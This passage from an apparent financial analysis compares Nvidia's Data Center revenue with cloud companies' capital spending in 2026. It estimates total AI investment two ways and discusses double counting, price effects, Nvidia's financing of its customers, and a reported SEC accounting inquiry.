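The second row assumes that Nvidia's sales are even within each quarter. The third allows for the time server makers take to build and deliver the racks, and with that adjustment the share of capex going to Nvidia rose. Removing Amazon's spending outside AWS halves the original decline. The Data Center ratio still rose under each of these changes.

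Chen (2026), in *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia*, makes a similar calculation for the five largest cloud operators. Their capex was $181.5 billion in the June 2026 quarter, and Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue was 26.8 cents per dollar of capex, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. By Chen's own figures, the ratio rose over the full year, although the full headline says that a dollar is buying less Nvidia than "one year ago". Capex was up 87%, so it must have been about $97 billion in the June 2025 quarter, when Hyperscale revenue was $24.2 billion, or 25 cents per dollar. The ratio then jumped by eight cents in a single quarter in autumn 2025, when Hyperscale revenue grew 45%, and any comparison that starts from that peak will show a decline.

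Chen's peak also implies capital spending of about $106 billion for five companies in a quarter when the four companies Fitzgerald counts spent $114 billion. Chen's figure is most likely lower because it includes only cash purchases of property and equipment, not finance leases.

The ratio also depends on which companies Hyperscale includes, which is uncertain. Oracle probably belongs because it runs a public cloud. Adding $14 billion to $20 billion of quarterly capex for Oracle would lower the latest ratio from 29% to 26% or 27%. The company that moved from ACIE has a larger effect. Without its purchases, the ratio for autumn 2025 would have been 27% rather than 31%.

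### Processors on another company's books

Nvidia named hyperscalers' purchases of capacity from AI clouds as one reason for ACIE's 25% growth in the July 2026 quarter. The Hyperscale ratio therefore understates hyperscalers' demand for Nvidia products, though Nvidia doesn't disclose the amount. Nvidia expects AI clouds to have 8 gigawatts of capacity by the end of 2026, up from about 3 gigawatts a year earlier.

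Finance leases distort the Hyperscale ratio further. If Microsoft rents a cluster from an AI cloud under a finance lease, Microsoft's capex rises by the value of the lease, but Nvidia still reports the sale of the processors under ACIE. The ratio falls even though Microsoft has gained access to more Nvidia processors.

AI clouds may find it harder to keep growing at this pace. Tunguz argues that Nvidia is becoming more selective about helping them with financing, which would make it more dependent on the hyperscalers again, and points to ACIE's dip from 45% to 44% of Data Center revenue. The dip is weak evidence because ACIE revenue still grew 18% that quarter, and the remarks Tunguz quotes came on a call three weeks after the quarter ended. Still, if Nvidia does hold back financing help, more of its revenue will have to come from customers that publish their capex.

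Revenue from a large order can also take years to appear in Nvidia's accounts. In August, Nvidia announced that AWS would deploy 2 million more Nvidia processors by July 2028, which averages 250,000 per quarter over eight quarters. An analyst who counted the whole order as sales in the next quarter would greatly overestimate that quarter's revenue.

### Forecasting Nvidia's sales from guidance

The table tests capex guidance as a forecast of Nvidia's revenue. It multiplies the four companies' January 2026 guidance for the year by the autumn 2025 ratios and compares the results with Nvidia's fiscal 2027 revenue, then does the same with October's guidance. The last column includes an estimate for the quarter to January 2027, based on Nvidia's $130 billion revenue forecast and the October quarter's customer mix.

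| Revenue | Forecast from January guidance ($645 billion) | Forecast from October guidance ($730 billion) | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hyperscale | $199 billion | $225 billion | About $220 billion |
| All Data Center | $290 billion | $328 billion | About $394 billion |

With the January guidance, the Hyperscale forecast would have been about 10% too low, which is respectable for a year ahead, and the Data Center forecast would have been 26% too low. Even with October's guidance, the Data Center forecast would have missed by 17%, because the main error was in ACIE, which the four companies' capex mostly doesn't cover. This test covers only one year and benefits from hindsight, because Nvidia hadn't yet published the Hyperscale series in January.

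Forecasts for a single quarter have been closer, though consistently too low. Nvidia forecast revenue of $108 billion for the October quarter, and actual revenue was 7% higher. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that analysts had expected $101.87 billion from Data Center. The result was about 6% above that. Analysts can use Nvidia's own guidance as well as the cloud companies', so their accuracy is weak evidence of how useful capex is by itself.

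The split of revenue between customer groups is harder to predict. S&P Global (2026) found that Hyperscale revenue for the July quarter beat analysts' expectations by 11.7%, while ACIE revenue missed them by 4.1%. Nvidia's reclassification of one company from ACIE to Hyperscale may explain nearly all of the Hyperscale beat, which was worth $5.1 billion. That company had bought $5.2 billion of products in the previous quarter. If analysts made their forecasts under the old classification and the company bought a similar amount again, then under that classification Hyperscale revenue was almost exactly as expected and ACIE revenue was higher than expected.

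In the October quarter, Nvidia's Hyperscale revenue grew by $11.4 billion and its ACIE revenue by $7.2 billion. In August, Nvidia had expected ACIE to provide most of that quarter's growth, with Hyperscale growth picking up again later.

Even good information about demand has limited value, partly because Nvidia can't supply enough to meet it. In August, Nvidia said that its customers' forecasts implied its growth would double the following year, but that it could supply enough for revenue growth of only about 70% in fiscal 2028. Kerravala reported that Nvidia raised that figure to 75% in November. While supply is short, a cloud company that raises its capital spending guidance by $10 billion may have to wait for Nvidia's processors, pay more for them, or buy other chips. Nvidia's sales over the next few quarters then depend more on how many systems its suppliers can deliver than on how much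 its customers want to spend.

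## Estimating total AI capital spending from the two series

Analysts can estimate the industry's total AI investment by adjusting either the cloud companies' capex or Nvidia's revenue, since neither figure matches that total.

The buyers' method starts from capex:

> AI investment = each company's capex × the share it spends on AI, added up + AI capex of the companies left out − anything counted twice

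The supplier's method starts from Nvidia's sales:

> AI investment = Nvidia's Data Center revenue ÷ Nvidia's share of the cost of an AI data center + the cost of data centers built on other chips

### The supplier's method

Nvidia's Data Center revenue was $75.2 billion in the April 2026 quarter, $89.0 billion in the July quarter and $107.6 billion in the October quarter. For the quarter to January 2027, Nvidia has forecast only its total revenue, $130.0 billion, and secwatch.observer notes that the forecast assumes no sales of data center processors to China. If Data Center keeps its 93% share, it will bring in $120.8 billion, for a fiscal 2027 total of about $393 billion. (Holding other sales at October's $8.2 billion gives $394 billion.)

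Fiscal 2027 is a poor match for calendar 2026. Its last quarter has 14 weeks, and the extra week adds about $8.6 billion in sales. The fiscal year also leaves out most of January 2026 and includes all of January 2027, when sales should be much higher. If we assume sales are spread evenly within each quarter, removing January 2027 and adding the missing weeks of January 2026 gives about $372 billion for calendar 2026.

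Nvidia's share of the cost is harder to estimate. On the August earnings call, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said a gigawatt of data center costs about $60 billion, up from perhaps $30 billion five years ago. Nvidia's potential revenue from a gigawatt of Vera Rubin is $40 billion, or 67% of the $60 billion, which leaves $20 billion for everything else. For Blackwell, Nvidia's part is $25 billion, but Huang gave no total. Nvidia's share is 56% if everything else also costs $20 billion, for a total of $45 billion, and 42% if the total is $60 billion.

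| Assumption | Nvidia's share | Nvidia-based sites, fiscal 2027 | Nvidia-based sites, calendar 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vera Rubin, $40 billion of $60 billion | 67% | $590 billion | $560 billion |
| Blackwell, $25 billion of $45 billion | 56% | $710 billion | $670 billion |
| Blackwell, $25 billion of $60 billion | 42% | $940 billion | $890 billion |

The 67% share is too high for 2026. Nvidia only began shipping Vera Rubin in volume in August, and *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) puts Vera Rubin's October-quarter sales at less than a fifth of Data Center revenue. A 67% share also leaves little room for other suppliers. Alphabet spends about 35% of its technical infrastructure money on data centers. At that rate, data centers would take $21 billion of the $60 billion, and Nvidia would have to supply all the servers and networking.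 The 42% share is too low, because it requires $35 billion of other costs at a Blackwell site when a newer site needs only $20 billion.

The growth of AI clouds offers a rough check on the Blackwell figure. Nvidia expects them to add 5 gigawatts in 2026, which at $25 billion a gigawatt would mean $125 billion of Nvidia products. That fits within ACIE revenue, which should be about $162 billion for calendar 2026 and also includes sales to ordinary businesses and governments. At $40 billion a gigawatt, AI clouds alone would need $200 billion of products, more than the whole category. The middle row, with $670 billion for the calendar year, is therefore the most plausible.

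The cost of sites built on other chips, such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, is mostly guesswork. In the September quarter, about 28% of capex at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta went to servers and networking from companies other than Nvidia. The same share of the year's $730 billion of capex is $204 billion, or about $315 billion with buildings added in Alphabet's proportions. This is a ceiling for those four companies, because the 28% also includes ordinary servers and the assembly of Nvidia's racks. Counting half of it adds about $160 billion and brings the total to $830 billion. The total still excludes other companies' sites, including Chinese data centers that run on Chinese chips.

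### The buyers' method

Nvidia expects the top five hyperscalers to have nearly $800 billion of capex in 2026. Amazon's spending outside its cloud business made up about 10% of the four largest companies' capex between April and September, so the AI share is unlikely to be above 90%. Ordinary cloud servers and storage must lower the share further, but the size of that reduction is a judgment call. An AI share of 75% to 90% would put AI capital spending at $600 billion to $720 billion.

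The companies left out are mainly AI clouds, AI developers, businesses and governments. Many of them don't publish their capex, but their purchases appear in Nvidia's ACIE revenue. Dividing the year's $162 billion of ACIE revenue by the 56% cost share gives about $290 billion for these companies' capital spending, which brings total AI capital spending to between $890 billion and $1,010 billion.

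The buyers' method gives $60 billion to $180 billion more than the supplier's method. The two results are less independent than they look, because both include the same $290 billion. For the hyperscalers alone, the supplier's method gives about $540 billion and the buyers' method gives $600 billion to $720 billion.

Construction probably explains part of the gap. A cloud company that is building for 2028 reports some of the cost as capex now, while the supplier's method adds nothing until Nvidia delivers the processors. At about $20 billion of other costs per gigawatt, a few extra gigawatts under construction could account for much of the gap.

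Slow payment works in the other direction. Nvidia has given some customers 90 days to a year to pay, which delays their cash capex.

The totals depend more on the assumptions than on any of the points above. Changing the AI share by ten percentage points changes the buyers' total by $80 billion. Lowering Nvidia's cost share from 67% to 42% raises the supplier's total from $720 billion to $1,050 billion. A reasonable estimate for 2026 is $0.8 trillion to $1 trillion, and a more precise figure would be hard to defend.

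### Why published totals differ

Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from how many companies they include. The research firm TrendForce, for example, counts nine.

| Total | Companies counted | 2026 | 2027 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company guidance in October | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta | $720–740 billion | Not included |
| Nvidia's figure in August | Top five hyperscalers | Nearly $800 billion | $1.3 trillion |
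| TrendForce | Nine cloud companies | $957 billion | Over $1.5 trillion |

Counting nine companies instead of five adds about $160 billion in 2026. TrendForce's earlier counts have included large Chinese cloud companies, which probably make up most of the difference. All three totals cover capex of every kind, including warehouses and ordinary servers, but leave out most of the AI clouds' spending. They therefore don't measure the same thing as the estimates above, even when a total is close to $1 trillion.

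The 2027 figures imply growth of roughly 60%. Nvidia expects its revenue to grow faster, by about 75% in fiscal 2028, which would put Data Center revenue near $690 billion. Nvidia-based sites would then cost about $1.03 trillion if Nvidia's share of the cost is 67%, as with Vera Rubin, or about $1.24 trillion if it is 56%, as with Blackwell. Nvidia expects supply to remain a bottleneck through at least the end of that fiscal year. If suppliers deliver less than planned, both Nvidia's revenue and its customers' capex will probably fall short.

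### Computing counted twice

Suppose an AI cloud buys a $10 billion cluster and rents it to Microsoft under a finance lease. The AI cloud reports $10 billion of capex, and Microsoft reports roughly another $10 billion for the lease. An analyst who adds the two gets $20 billion for one cluster.

The supplier's method avoids this error because it counts Nvidia's revenue from the cluster only once. The buyers' method, as worked above, can count the cluster twice, because it adds AI clouds' spending to hyperscaler capex that may include leases of the same equipment. The size of the correction is unknown because Nvidia doesn't disclose how much capacity hyperscalers rent this way. Analysts can avoid most of the problem by using cash capex for every company, though they then need to treat lease repayments separately.

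Adding money raised by AI companies to capex leads to the same mistake. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, said in August that venture investors had put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026 and that about 70% of such funding goes on computing. That implies about $280 billion of computing spending, but adding it to capex would count the same spending twice. A startup typically spends the money on cloud services, and the cloud company uses that income, or borrows against it, to buy servers already counted in capex.

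### Prices and computing power

Part of the forecast growth in both series will come from higher prices. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from 75% in the July quarter to between 71% and 72% in the January quarter, largely because of memory prices. Its product costs would then rise from 25 cents per dollar of sales to about 28.5 cents, an increase of 14%. Nvidia has absorbed much of the added cost so far, but its planned price increases will pass some of it on to customers.

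If those increases averaged 10%, to take an illustrative figure, revenue growth of 75% would mean that product volume grew only 59%. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at Bernstein, asked on the August call how much of the coming year's growth would come from price. Huang talked about new customers and selling more equipment per gigawatt, but gave no figure for price.

The move to Vera Rubin has a larger effect. Fiscal 2027 revenue of $393 billion would equip 15.7 gigawatts with Blackwell at $25 billion a gigawatt. Fiscal 2028 revenue of $690 billion would equip about 17 gigawatts with Vera Rubin at $40 billion a gigawatt. Revenue would grow by 75%, but electrical capacity would grow by only about 10%, or somewhat more if each year's sales included both generations.

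Computing power would grow much faster than capacity, since newer processors do more work with the same electricity. Nvidia says Vera Rubin delivers 30 times the throughput per megawatt of Grace Blackwell Ultra. This figure probably reflects favorable workloads, but even a threefold improvement would make computing power grow faster than spending. Adjusting for prices alone would therefore understate the growth in AI computing.

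### Nvidia's financing of its customers

Nvidia also helps finance its own sales. The amounts below are from its filing for the July 2026 quarter, except the figure for customers' unpaid bills, which is from October.

| Kind of support | Amount | When Nvidia pays or is at risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shares and similar stakes in other companies | $99 billion | Already holds them |
| Further share purchases it has promised | $25 billion | $18 billion of it by January 2027 |
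| Guarantees for an OpenAI campus in Ohio | Up to $105 billion | If the tenant defaults, from fiscal 2029 at the earliest |
| Lease guarantees for AI clouds | Up to $3.5 billion | If an AI cloud defaults |
| Commitments to rent capacity from AI clouds | $36 billion | From fiscal 2028, less what others rent |
| Customers' unpaid bills | $81 billion | Already delivered the products |

Adding up this column would be misleading. The $99 billion is the value of the stakes on Nvidia's books, not what Nvidia paid for them. They were worth $40 billion in January. Over the next six months Nvidia bought $42.4 billion more, sold $7.2 billion and recorded gains of $23.7 billion. It describes nearly $50 billion of its investments as going to leading AI developers, and some of the other companies it has invested in may buy little or nothing from it.

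The Ohio guarantees cover parts of the lease and power payments for 4.25 gigawatts, in nine phases. Each guarantee takes effect when its lease begins and shrinks over the 20-year term, and they all end if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating. In return, the campus will use only Nvidia's AI equipment, with limited exceptions.

The $36 billion covers a different arrangement, in which an AI cloud buys Nvidia's hardware and Nvidia promises to rent some of the capacity if nobody else does. If the AI cloud sells that capacity to other customers at a better price, Nvidia's obligation shrinks, and in some cases Nvidia gets a share of the income. Lenders are more willing to finance a data center when part of its revenue is guaranteed.

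In what critics call circular financing, Nvidia invests in an AI developer, the developer pays a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company buys more Nvidia processors. Nvidia's revenue then looks like outside demand, though some of the money came from Nvidia. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, argues that Nvidia extended payment terms and built up guarantees and investments to fund the buyers behind its fastest growth. Vivek Arya of Bank of America raised another doubt on the August call, noting that OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which Nvidia is supporting, are also designing their own chips.

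Nvidia replies that the demand is real but the developers cannot yet get financing alone. Kress said their revenue is growing quickly, but they lack the credit ratings and decades-long contracts that lenders want, so their growth is "limited by compute." Outside investors still have to approve each project, and Nvidia says it can redeploy the processors if a customer fails.

The longer payment terms don't fit Tunguz's argument well. According to its filing, Nvidia offers them only on purchases by investment-grade customers, which lenders consider fairly safe, and many AI clouds and developers aren't investment-grade. Even so, the average time to collect payment rose from 45 days to 60 in July, by Tunguz's count, and was about 64 days based on October's figures. In July, five direct customers accounted for 70% of the money owed to Nvidia, or about $44 billion.

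The investments are better evidence for the critics. Nvidia's $42.4 billion of purchases in the first half of fiscal 2027 equaled 26% of its Data Center revenue in that period. The amount that came back as sales must be smaller, since companies also spend investors' money on salaries and other suppliers. But Nvidia's dependence on customers it supports financially may grow. Kress expects AI developers that need this support to account for roughly a quarter of Nvidia's business next year, or about $185 billion of revenue at the forecast growth rate.

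Servers bought with Nvidia's support still count as AI investment, so the support does not make the estimates wrong. However, adding Nvidia's investments to capex would count the same money twice when the recipients spend it on equipment. The support matters more for forecasts, because without it some planned data centers would probably go unbuilt or use cheaper chips, even if people still wanted the AI services.

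### The accounting inquiry

In November 2026, American media reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, was investigating Nvidia's accounting. *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026), an Agence France-Presse story in The New Indian Express, said the inquiry was at an early stage and could end without charges. The Wall Street Journal could not establish the inquiry's precise focus, so it is not publicly known whether the SEC is questioning the amount of revenue Nvidia reported.

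The SEC may be examining Nvidia's switch from billing addresses to customer headquarters in its regional figures, which removed Singapore from the breakdown despite substantial business there. A problem limited to those figures would leave the $393 billion unchanged, because the switch moved sales between countries without changing the total. If the SEC found that Nvidia had recorded sales too early or in the wrong amount, analysts would have to redo the supplier's method and the part of the buyers' method that relies on ACIE revenue.
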